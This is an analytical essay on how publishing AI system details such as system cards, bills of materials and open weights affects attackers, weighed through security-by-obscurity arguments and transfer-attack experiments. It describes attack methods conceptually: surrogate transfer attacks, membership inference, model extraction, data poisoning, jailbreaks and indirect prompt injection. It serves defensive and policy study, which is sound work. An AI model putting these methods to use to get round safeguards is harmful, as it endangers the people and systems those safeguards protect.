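# How publishing AI system details without privacy filtering affects the attack surface

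## What AI developers disclose and what a privacy filter removes

Companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish a lot about them, including test results, lists of components, the instructions a chatbot runs on, and sometimes the model itself. A transparency disclosure is anything a developer or operator releases so that other people can understand, check or trust a system. Regulators, customers and researchers read these disclosures, but attackers can read them too. The disclosures may therefore widen the attack surface, which is the set of points and pieces of knowledge someone can use to harm a system or the people whose data it holds.

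*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023), a catalogue of conflicts between ethical aims, warns that details such as a neural network's architecture, training procedure and datasets can help someone re-identify individuals or target an attack that makes the system malfunction. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security sections to the standard documents but acknowledges that potential attackers could read them.

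A privacy filter is any step before release that removes sensitive details about people or the AI system, makes them less precise, adds noise to them or restricts who may see them. A raw disclosure is one published without this step.

### What developers publish

The most familiar disclosure is the model card, a short document on a single model's purpose, performance and known limits. OpenAI's card for Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal data in text, reports benchmark results and tests in several languages and under adversarial conditions. A system card covers the whole product around a model. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which describes capabilities, safety tests and evaluations by outside organisations. They want system cards to also cover surrounding components such as databases, caches and access controls,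 partly because this "reveals the attack surface and data flows". They mean this as a benefit to defenders, but the same information could help attackers.

An AI bill of materials is closer to a parts list. Model cards mainly document behaviour and intended use, while a bill of materials puts supply-chain information into a machine-readable format (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary set of minimum contents (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). One entry would give a model's name, version, producer and a cryptographic hash of its weights, which lets a buyer check the file. Another would describe how data flows between components, including input and output endpoints and the external services the system calls.

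System prompts are the standing instructions an operator gives a model before every conversation. In a hypothetical case from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the operator of a health chatbot adds a line to the system prompt telling it to defer to a medical professional whenever wellness trends come up. In the same case, users trick the chatbot into giving dangerous advice, and the operator then reports the incident in a new version of its system card, with a hazard number, the safeguards it changed and a summary of the fix.

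Other disclosures come from the running system. A bank's software may explain a single decision, such as refusing a loan because of poor credit history. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show why people want explanations: an applicant can judge whether the reason is sound, and a reason based on a protected characteristic would expose discrimination. A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, as when an image classifier returns "melanoma, 0.93" rather than "melanoma". An execution trace is the step-by-step record of an AI agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. For an agent that pays invoices, the trace might show that it searched a mailbox, opened a supplier's bill and sent an account number to a payment service.

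Finally, developers can publish parts of the system itself. Open weights means publishing a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. OpenAI released Privacy Filter this way, under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it. Open data means publishing the training data, such as a collection of web images with their captions. An open pipeline adds the code and settings, such as the script used to choose which images to keep. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from closed interfaces through conditional release to unrestricted download, and stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. Developers therefore have to do any filtering before they publish.

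*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found AI documentation spread across white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and blog posts. A developer who removes a detail from the system card may well have left it in a repository.

### Four operations on one entry

Here is an invented entry from the system card of an invented pharmacy assistant, in its raw form:

> The refill assistant runs on model version 4.2.1. A classifier blocks any message with a risk score above 0.82. We tuned the classifier on chats from 1,314 patients of the Leeds branch, including a 67-year-old man with a rare metabolic disease. In our tests, 37 of 400 attempts to read another patient's prescriptions succeeded. Appendix C lists the prompts we used.

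And after a privacy filter:

> The refill assistant runs on model version 4, and a classifier blocks messages with a high risk score. We tuned the classifier on chats from about 1,309 patients in the north of England; we added random noise to this count. In our tests, 37 of 400 attempts to read another patient's prescriptions succeeded. Our auditor and the regulator have the prompts we used.

The developer has removed all mention of the 67-year-old, since no reader needs to know about him to judge the assistant. The version number, the threshold and the branch remain in less precise form.

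Random noise of a few units in each edition's patient count makes it harder to infer that a particular person was in the data. Suppose the developer instead published exact counts in two successive editions, and between them one patient, known to a neighbour, asked the pharmacy to delete his chats. If nothing else changed, the neighbour could infer from a drop from 1,314 to 1,313 that the man had been in the data.

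A smaller audience receives the test prompts in full. Sanderson and colleagues suggest this kind of partial transparency, with the amount of detail depending on how far the developer trusts the recipient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying it to audit reports, with summarised or redacted versions for outsiders and complete ones for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. Some AI laws also allow redaction.

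The filter leaves the failure rate, 37 in 400, unchanged. That figure might encourage an attacker, but it is the number a pharmacy customer most needs, and removing it would defeat the card's purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They would publish design, evaluation methods, governance and high-level hazards, but share red-team prompts (the inputs testers use to provoke failures), filter thresholds and recipes for bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels. The boundary is a judgement in each case, and filters can also fail to work as intended.

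### Other things called filters

A content filter, such as the pharmacy's classifier, checks what users send to a running system and what the model answers, and blocks whatever the operator has ruled out. A privacy filter removes details from documents and files before publication. In the example, it hid one of the classifier's settings.

The name "privacy filter" also has an older technical meaning in differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis looks nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Formally, a randomised analysis $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

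$$P[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure. Each further analysis of the same data leaks a little more, so whoever holds the data sets a total privacy budget. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, defined a privacy filter as a stopping rule for that budget. After each analysis it returns "continue" or "halt", and with high probability it halts before the accumulated loss exceeds the limit. With a budget of 1 and analyses that use 0.3 each, an analyst gets three answers, because a fourth would bring the simple sum to 1.2. Rogers and colleagues addressed the fact that a real analyst decides what to ask next, and how much of the budget to use on it, after seeing earlier answers. They proved that adding up the amounts used still works in that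 setting, but that putting the amounts actually used into the tighter standard formula does not always give a valid bound. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) still uses the term in this sense.

Such a rule can govern noisy statistics like the patient count. It has no bearing on whether to print the classifier's threshold.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the masking model, labels eight kinds of text, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords, so that a developer can mask them. This amounts to the "remove" operation for those eight kinds, but it would leave the threshold unmasked. OpenAI warns that the model is not an anonymisation tool.

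### Harm to people and harm to the system

Some attacks aim to learn about individual people in the disclosed data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in a model's training data, which is damaging if the model was trained on, for example, patients of an HIV clinic. Reconstruction attacks recover the content of records. The victims are often people who never used the system and have no say in how its developer documents it.

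Attacks on the system aim to make it misbehave or to copy it. An attacker might craft an input that a classifier mislabels, or persuade a chatbot to break its rules. In model extraction, the attacker rebuilds all or part of a model from its responses to queries.

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use "privacy" for the confidentiality of the model as well as that of the people in its data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of these attacks (NIST (2025)) therefore classes both model extraction and membership inference as "privacy compromise". It's better to separate the two meanings when judging a disclosure. Deleting the 67-year-old protects him but leaves the classifier as exposed as before, while deleting the threshold protects the classifier but not him. Some details affect both, such as a published list of training records, which can expose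 the people in it and also help an attacker build a good copy of the model.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attacks by what they assume the attacker knows about the model, its data, its defences and its instructions. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture, hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) and defences. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, which testers make to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the ordinary interface, sending queries and reading answers. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

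Gray-box attacks fall between black-box and white-box attacks, and most disclosures give an attacker this intermediate level of knowledge. Someone who has read a bill of materials may know the model's architecture but not have its parameters. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who downloads open weights is still a gray-box attacker if the training data is secret, though "white-box" is also used more loosely for any attacker who has the weights.

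An attacker who can't inspect the target model can use a transfer attack, which means developing the attack on a surrogate model that he owns and can inspect freely, then trying it on the target. This can work because models with similar designs and training data tend to make similar mistakes. Disclosures help the attacker choose or train a surrogate. If the target's weights are open, the surrogate can be an exact copy, and the attacker can test the attack for as long as he likes without sending queries that the operator might notice.

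### The marginal effect

None of this establishes that a given document makes much difference. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. The marginal effect of a disclosure is a difference between two such rates:

$$\text{marginal effect}=s_{\text{raw}}-s_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $s_{\text{raw}}$ is the rate for attackers who have the raw disclosure, and $s_{\text{baseline}}$ is the rate for attackers who have no disclosure, or a filtered one.

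In a hypothetical example, attacks on the pharmacy assistant succeed in 62 of 100 attempts with no documentation, 66 with the filtered system card, and 68 with the raw card. Publishing the raw card therefore adds 6 percentage points to the success rate, and filtering it would prevent 2 of them. A headline could truthfully report that attackers with the published card succeed 68% of the time, but it would leave out the 62% success rate without any documentation, which comes from weaknesses in the assistant itself.

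Even the 6-point difference between 68% and 62% is doubtful, because its standard error is about 6.7 points with 100 independent attempts per group. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take around 2,000 attempts per group.

The debate over open models uses a similar idea, marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk that open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a different baseline. It first estimates the risk from, for example, ransomware without significant use of AI, and then estimates how much AI adds. A marginal risk figure means little without its baseline, and often nobody has measured that baseline. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations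 of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many slight increases in risk, each acceptable next to the one before, add up to a large one. The same could happen with documentation if a developer compares each new card or trace with a baseline that already includes everything it published earlier, because every step can look harmless. At least one comparison should therefore use an attacker with no documents as the baseline.

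### A direct test

An experiment could test whether raw disclosure makes attacks easier. Researchers would document one system twice, with and without the privacy filter, and randomly assign attackers to receive the raw documents, the filtered documents or no documents. Every group would have the same goals, time, computing power and number of queries. The groups would also need to be equally capable, or differences in their results could come from skill instead of the documents. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average if they are large enough, and if the attackers are AI agents, every group can use copies of the same one.

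The filtered group must also be unable to find the raw details elsewhere, so the experiment can't use a system whose documentation is already widely available online. The experimenters should count attacks on people separately from attacks on the system, because a filter that masks every name may do nothing to protect the classifier.

If attackers succeeded clearly more often with the raw documents than with the filtered ones, that would support the claim for that system and those attackers. If both groups did equally well, and better than attackers with no documents, the documents helped and the filter removed the wrong details. If all three groups did equally well in a test large enough to detect a difference that matters, the attackers got nothing from the documents that they could not get by querying the system.

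## The argument over whether hiding system details protects AI

A privacy filter that deletes a classifier's threshold protects the classifier only by keeping the threshold secret. Security engineers call this security by obscurity, usually as a criticism, and advocates of open AI often borrow their arguments against it. But engineers developed those arguments for ciphers and ordinary software, and some of the premises don't hold for language models.

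### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known, as Hall, Mundahl and Park translate it in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), is that a cipher system should work without secrecy and cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Everything about a cipher can be public except the key, a short secret value that its users choose and can change.

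An army that loses a cipher key can quickly choose another. If its security depends on the design of the cipher machine, one captured machine reveals the secret, and the army has to design, build and distribute new ones. A good 128-bit key is also very hard to guess because it has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, whereas a competent engineer can often work out a hidden design by taking the machine apart.

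The pharmacy assistant from the earlier example has some keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, such as staff passwords. Its blocking threshold of 0.82 is harder to classify. Like a key, it can be changed in a minute, but an attacker who sends enough messages can estimate the new value from which ones get through. The model's weights are a design secret, since replacing them means training another model.

Patients' medical histories can't be replaced once they are exposed, and Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish them, because they are part of what the system should protect. Hall and colleagues point out that most security systems keep a fairly clear line between the design and the private data that passes through it. Training blurs that line, because the data shapes how the model behaves, and outsiders who can't see the data can't fully analyse the model. Hall and colleagues also note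 that when organisations published supposedly anonymised search logs, film histories and census data, researchers re-identified people in them, and nobody could undo the publication.

### What the criticism of obscurity implies

Hall and colleagues at New York University accept that hiding a design can make attacks harder, since attackers first have to work out how the system functions, but they object to secrecy as the main defence. A developer who relies on it may feel safe while the flaws remain, and an attacker can find a flaw that the developer never documented. They also argue from decades of experience that secrecy tends to weaken designs over time, because fewer people examine a hidden system and designers elsewhere can't learn from its mistakes.

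Critics of secrecy say explicitly that developers need not publish everything. They recommend disclosing information in stages. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer first and the public later, which leaves time for a fix. NIST runs open competitions in which anyone may try to break a proposed encryption algorithm. Companies then use the surviving algorithms in products whose wider designs stay secret.

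They would like AI developers to state what a system does not protect against as precisely as what it does. The developer might write on the pharmacy's card that the assistant can't tell a patient from someone who has taken the patient's phone. Customers need to know that, and the developer can tell them without publishing the threshold.

When people learn which metric decides an outcome, they start to game it, so publishing the metric can make the system less effective. But a reader who can't see the metric may be unable to judge whether the system is biased. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a design doesn't normally make the product less useful.

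A privacy filter is therefore compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as one layer of protection among several. A developer can check whether it is the only layer by giving testers the raw card and seeing whether the system still resists attack, which is the purpose of the white-box test described earlier.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Hall and colleagues describe a consensus among security researchers that openness usually improves security. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions openness makes no difference, because it helps attackers and defenders equally.

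He started from a standard model of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Suppose that bug $i$ causes a failure at rate $E_i$, so that the probability of it surviving $t$ random tests is $e^{-E_it}$. The failure rate of the whole program is the sum of the bugs' rates, each multiplied by the probability that the bug is still there:

$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i\,e^{-E_it}\approx\frac{K}{t}$$

The constant $K$ depends on the initial quality of the code. The approximation works because, in a large program, the number of bugs with a failure rate near $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so rare bugs far outnumber common ones. The sum then becomes $\int \varepsilon\,(K/\varepsilon)\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon = K/t$.

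Now suppose the developer hides the source code, which makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. Testers remove fewer bugs, because $t$ hours of testing do the work of only $t/\lambda$. Attackers don't have the source either, so they find the remaining bugs $\lambda$ times more slowly. The two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}$$

Suppose $K=1$, $\lambda=5$, and testers spend 10,000 hours without the source. This is equivalent to 2,000 hours of testing with the source, so an attacker with the source would find a bug about every 2,000 hours. An attacker without it would need five times as long, or 10,000 hours. If everyone had worked with the source from the beginning, an attacker would also have needed 10,000 hours.

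Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, lists the premises. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, people must discover them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as someone finds it.

The cancellation also requires attackers and defenders to have the same access, which a privacy filter deliberately prevents. If the developer's own staff test with full documentation while attackers see only the filtered version, the attackers' rate falls to $K/\lambda t$. Anderson considered a similar arrangement for commercial software, where insiders test with the source before outsiders test without it. He expected the insiders' advantage to disappear quickly, because a few dozen employees can't match tens of thousands of outside testers, even with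 $\lambda$ as high as 100. An AI developer whose staff and auditors do most of the effective testing might keep more of the advantage. Conversely, if everyone tests without the details and the developer then publishes them, attackers start at $\lambda K/t$, and the extra risk lasts until testing with the details catches up.

Anderson, who did not claim that real systems are symmetrical, compared his result to an economics theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money on average. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised very different amounts in different countries, and the theorem helped economists see which conditions had caused the differences.

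Several of Anderson's own examples favour attackers. In one, a program has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having already fixed the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand. In another, the vendor doesn't act. Anderson's group once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about which was to blame.

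He also described the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For years, few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Both sides of the argument could cite this history, because obscurity had kept researchers away and let related flaws accumulate, but publication then helped attackers a great deal.

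### Swire's conditions for useful disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to reconcile the security engineers' slogan "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his model as having two variables: how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
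|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The pharmacy's documents would fall into different cells of this table. The rules staff use to spot abusive accounts belong in the military cell, because reading them would help an attacker a lot and a customer little. The test prompts help both sides, which is why the filtered card gave them only to the auditor and the regulator.

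Swire also considered how often an attacker can try. A concealed trench surprises the first soldiers who reach it, but the survivors warn the rest. Secrecy loses most of its value when attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), already treated communication among attackers as a separate factor. In the later model, the variable $L$ stands for what an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). The post notes that the model ranks such factors only as high or low. It also reports Swire's exception for surveillance, where secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

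In Swire's analysis, the open-source position assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to others who need them. Publishing is the right choice when all three assumptions hold. They hold best when a system has many independent users, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when no authority can order them to install a fix. An army can identify its own people and give them orders, so it gains less from publishing.

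A chatbot that runs on its operator's servers has features of both settings. Anyone can probe it thousands of times for little money, so secrets about its behaviour won't last. But the operator controls the only copy and can install a fix without telling anyone how the fix works. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text on websites hoping a developer will train on it, is much closer to a first-time attack. The attacker may wait months and never learn whether the text got in. On Swire's reasoning, secrecy about how a developer filters training data should last longer than secrecy about what a chatbot refuses to answer.

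### Where language models break the premises

For ordinary software, the evidence is at least compatible with Anderson's symmetry. In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), Zingg, Tramèr and two colleagues at ETH Zurich cite an empirical comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. They name four differences between software and language models, and argue that the comparison therefore doesn't carry over, even to fully transparent models whose developers publish the weights, data and pipeline.

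Users of open-source software can often check a distributed program by rebuilding it from the published code and comparing the two versions bit by bit. This isn't practical for a large language model, because training costs too much to repeat and two runs with the same data and code almost certainly produce different weights. Open-source review relies on the seldom-stated assumption that the published design is the system in use, and outsiders can't confirm that for a language model by rebuilding it. They may study a filtered dataset without knowing whether the developer trained on it. Researchers have produced a verifiable training run for a model with a billion parameters, but not yet for frontier models. Outsiders can still test published weights directly, so the problem affects claims about how a model was made more than claims about what it does.

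AI models are harder to interpret than source code, which programmers write for other people to read. Readers can't clearly trace a model's behaviour to its weights, and its training data is too large to inspect in depth. That undermines Swire's assumption that disclosure improves the design of defences, because reviewers who can't find the flaws can't propose repairs. It also casts doubt on Anderson's use of a single $\lambda$ for attackers and defenders. An attacker can use the weights to search automatically for one input that works, without understanding why it works, while a defender would like to rule out all such inputs. This only partly breaks the symmetry, since defenders can run the same searches. Zingg and colleagues think that finding a flaw currently depends mostly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that attackers may have more reason to use it. They add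 that low interpretability also hampers saboteurs, who can't easily predict what a planted flaw will do.

Language models are harder to patch than most software. Most software patches change a few lines of code and are delivered through established update systems. Developers can try to remove a flaw from a language model with light retraining, but this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the flaw better. Full retraining is expensive and may not solve the problem, since even a model trained on harmless data can generate harmful text.

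This is the clearest break with Anderson's premises, because he assumed that developers fix the flaws they find. Slow repair alone would preserve the symmetry. IBM once waited for the eighth report of a mainframe bug before fixing it, but hiding the code would have delayed all eight reports by the same factor, so $\lambda$ would still cancel. Testing never reduces the number of flaws that nobody can fix, however, so they contribute $\sum E_i$ to the failure rate in an open system and $\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum E_i$ in a closed one. For these flaws, openness speeds up attackers by the full factor $\lambda$ and gives defenders no compensating benefit. Experiments that vary what the attacker knows could measure $\lambda$ for language models.

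A company that installs a software patch usually protects itself, so it has a reason to hurry. With a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own rules, the victims may not be users at all. If someone uses one to get help with a weapon, the people harmed may never have used the model. The attacker has no reason to install the improved version, and well-behaved users who install it protect nobody. Swire's assumption that disclosure spreads effective defences to the people who need them fails here. This problem doesn't apply to every attack. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page so that another person's AI agent will follow them. The victim is then a user, who does benefit from an update.

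Zingg and colleagues conclude that patching and the position of the victims give attackers the advantage in jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their argument rests largely on published weights, which nobody can recall, so an attacker can keep using the vulnerable version. The operator of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once, filter its answers and close abusive accounts. Retraining is still expensive for that operator, but the argument gives much less reason to worry about a detailed system card than about a release of weights.

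### Flaws that outsiders find

The main reply is that openness also helps outsiders find and report flaws. Zingg and colleagues concede much of this. They write that much of what researchers know about language-model vulnerabilities came from work on open-weight models and was then applied to closed ones. One paper they cite traced refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, to a single direction in its internal activity, which researchers can't see without the weights. Open weights also let users scan a model for known weaknesses, and reviewers can find problems in a published pipeline's ordinary code, as they do in other software. For instance, some models on public platforms come with malicious loading scripts that a reader of the code could catch.

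Anderson's model counts attacks and repairs on one system at a time, so it leaves out how a flaw that researchers discover in an open model can help the operator of a closed one, who is in a better position to act on it. But attacks also transfer between models. Zingg and colleagues report that they sometimes succeed even against unrelated models, which also conflicts with Anderson's premise that bugs are independent. A developer who publishes weights may therefore both improve competitors' defences and expose them to new attacks. No one has measured both effects, and Zingg and colleagues call for research to quantify the added risk from each component. Their claim that the balance favours attackers is a reasoned judgement, and I would trust it most for jailbreaks of downloaded models.

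Openness also helps only to the extent that people examine what is published. Anderson observed that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, and that volunteers mostly fix whatever irritates them. Hall and colleagues add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, so a developer can publish a long system card and still keep outside testers away.

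A developer can provide some of the benefit of publication by showing a closed model's weights, data and pipeline to a government or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend legal protection for outside evaluators, known as safe harbours, and requirements that companies publish more. Selective access keeps the sensitive details from most attackers, but Zingg and colleagues note that it also limits how much scrutiny the model receives. An auditor has as much trouble as anyone else connecting the weights to the data and code, and may inspect components that the developer never used.

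## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Researchers can measure the effect of a disclosure by running the same attack with and without the disclosed information. They have mostly tested single facts that a system card might contain, such as whether a model has a defence or which base model its developer started from.

The measured value of a disclosure depends heavily on what the uninformed attacker does. An attacker who lacks a fact can guess it, possibly wrongly, or use an attack that doesn't need it. Disclosing the fact looks very valuable if the attacker guesses badly, but a good guess often makes the disclosure look nearly worthless.

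### The FAIL model

An early scheme for varying knowledge came from Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They found the labels "white-box" and "black-box" too coarse for real systems. A commercial malware detector, for example, may have a well-known architecture but private training data, and may combine familiar features of a file with secret ones such as its reputation score. They described attackers along four dimensions instead:

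- **Features:** which of the model's inputs can the attacker see?
- **Algorithm:** does the attacker know the type of model, how the developer trained it, and its parameters?
- **Instances:** how much of the training data does the attacker have?
- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker change?

Published documentation can add to an attacker's knowledge of features, algorithm and instances, but it rarely changes the attacker's leverage, which depends on access.

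Suciu and colleagues tried the scheme on a classifier of handwritten digits. They used an existing attack that alters an image until the classifier labels it as a digit the attacker chose. In each of 11 conditions, they prepared 100 attacks on a surrogate model and counted how many also fooled the victim's model.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim's model |
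|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| The outer pixels of each image | 67–86% | 3–7% |
| The exact architecture | 82–99% | 10–20% |
| Part of the training data | 90% or more | 18–19% |
| The ability to change some pixels | 80% | 4–80% |

An attacker with 70% of the training data succeeded 18% of the time, against 80% for an attacker with full knowledge. The fully informed attacker could work on the victim's model itself, while the others had to train an imitation, and the attack transferred poorly even from close imitations. The 62-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of the missing data alone. Among the attackers who used imitations, those who couldn't see the outer pixels did worst, and Suciu and colleagues suggest secret features as a promising direction for defence.

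Attackers who tested only on their own surrogates would also have badly overestimated their success. One attacker with cropped images would have expected 86% success but achieved 7%.

Keeping the same kind of information secret protected some systems much more than others. Suciu and colleagues also designed a poisoning attack, which plants misleading examples in the training data. Against a classifier of colour photographs, the attack succeeded between 62% and 79% of the time whatever information the attacker lacked, so secrecy made little difference. Against a detector of Android malware, hiding some of the features reduced the success rate from 50% to 12%, and hiding more of them reduced it to 3%.

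### Disclosing that a model has a defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied a developer who reveals whether an image classifier has a defence, but not which one. This is about as little as a developer could disclose. They chose it partly because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publicise their defences.

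The attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to cause a model to make a mistake. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog so that a classifier labels it a cat. A defended model is one whose developer has tried to prevent this, for example by training it to resist altered images.

Fenaux and colleagues considered only transfer attacks in which the attacker submits the altered image to the target once, without earlier queries. They argue that this is the most realistic threat, because developers can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the parameters secret and hamper black-box attacks by limiting queries. The disclosure could help the attacker decide whether to prepare the image on a defended or an undefended surrogate.

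The researchers collected 190 public models and excluded nine that didn't work with at least one of the attacks. Of the remaining 181, 92 were undefended and 89 defended. They used 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets, and ran nine attacks on two standard image collections. They used the 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and 5,000 images from ImageNet, which contains larger pictures in 1,000 classes. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, or 4 on ImageNet.

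In the short version published at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, Fenaux and colleagues averaged the results over the nine attacks. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate.

| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.3 | 7.1 |
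| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

On average, attackers did better in every row when the surrogate matched the target. The biggest gain against defended models came with VNI-FGSM, an attack that changes an image step by step to raise the surrogate's error. On CIFAR-10, it added 3.40 points of error with an undefended surrogate and 17.19 with a defended one, about five times as much. On ImageNet, it added 1.67 and 8.07 points, a 4.8-fold difference. The full paper's text gives multipliers of roughly 4 and 3.86 because Fenaux and colleagues divide the increase by the starting value.

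The attacker didn't need a surrogate with the same defence as the target, or even a particularly good defence. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to a white-box attack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The more resistant models weren't consistently better for preparing attacks, so an attacker can benefit from knowing only that the target has a defence.

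Not every attack followed the pattern. Two of the weakest, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the surrogate was undefended. The LGV attack worked very well against undefended CIFAR-10 models even with most of the defended surrogates. It retrains the surrogate first, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the retraining removes much of the defence.

The 13.79-point gain for VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 is relative to an attacker who wrongly assumed that the target had no defence. Researchers had made much the same assumption, since existing evaluations of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. But an attacker who considers what a sensible developer would do might guess that the target has a defence without being told.

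### What the disclosure costs against a strategic attacker

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to study this guess. The defender chooses a defended or undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the payoff is the target's error rate. The attacker wants it to be high and the defender wants it to be low. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates in percent are:

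| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose the defender keeps its choice secret and runs the undefended model with probability $q$. An attacker with an undefended surrogate can expect an error rate of

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=30.01+28.15q,$$

and an attacker with a defended surrogate can expect

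$$34.84q+36.41(1-q)=36.41-1.57q.$$

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher rate. As $q$ increases, one expression rises and the other falls, so the defender keeps the higher of the two as low as possible by making them equal:

$$q=\frac{36.41-30.01}{28.15+1.57}=\frac{6.40}{29.72}\approx 21.53\%$$

With this mix, the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. By a similar calculation, the attacker uses the undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

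If the defender must reveal which model it is running before the attacker chooses an attack, the attacker will match the attack to that model. The error rate will then be 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender always uses the defended model. Disclosure raises the error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%, an increase of 0.34 points, or about 17 extra mistakes in 5,000 images.

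This is far less than the 6.40 points that an attacker gains by matching a defended target. An attacker loses those points by guessing wrong, but a strategic attacker seldom does, because even without disclosure he uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. Secrecy helps only by letting the defender sometimes run an undefended model without the attacker knowing. An attacker with a defended surrogate then causes an error rate of 34.84% instead of 36.41%. The difference is 1.57 points, and 21.53% of that is 0.34 points.

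Even those 1.57 points come from mistakes the models make without any attack. The undefended ImageNet models had a baseline error rate of 24.22% and the defended ones 28.34%, because defences tend to reduce accuracy. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM added 10.62 points of error to the undefended models and 8.07 to the defended ones. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack added, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, so the defender would always use it and would lose nothing from disclosure.

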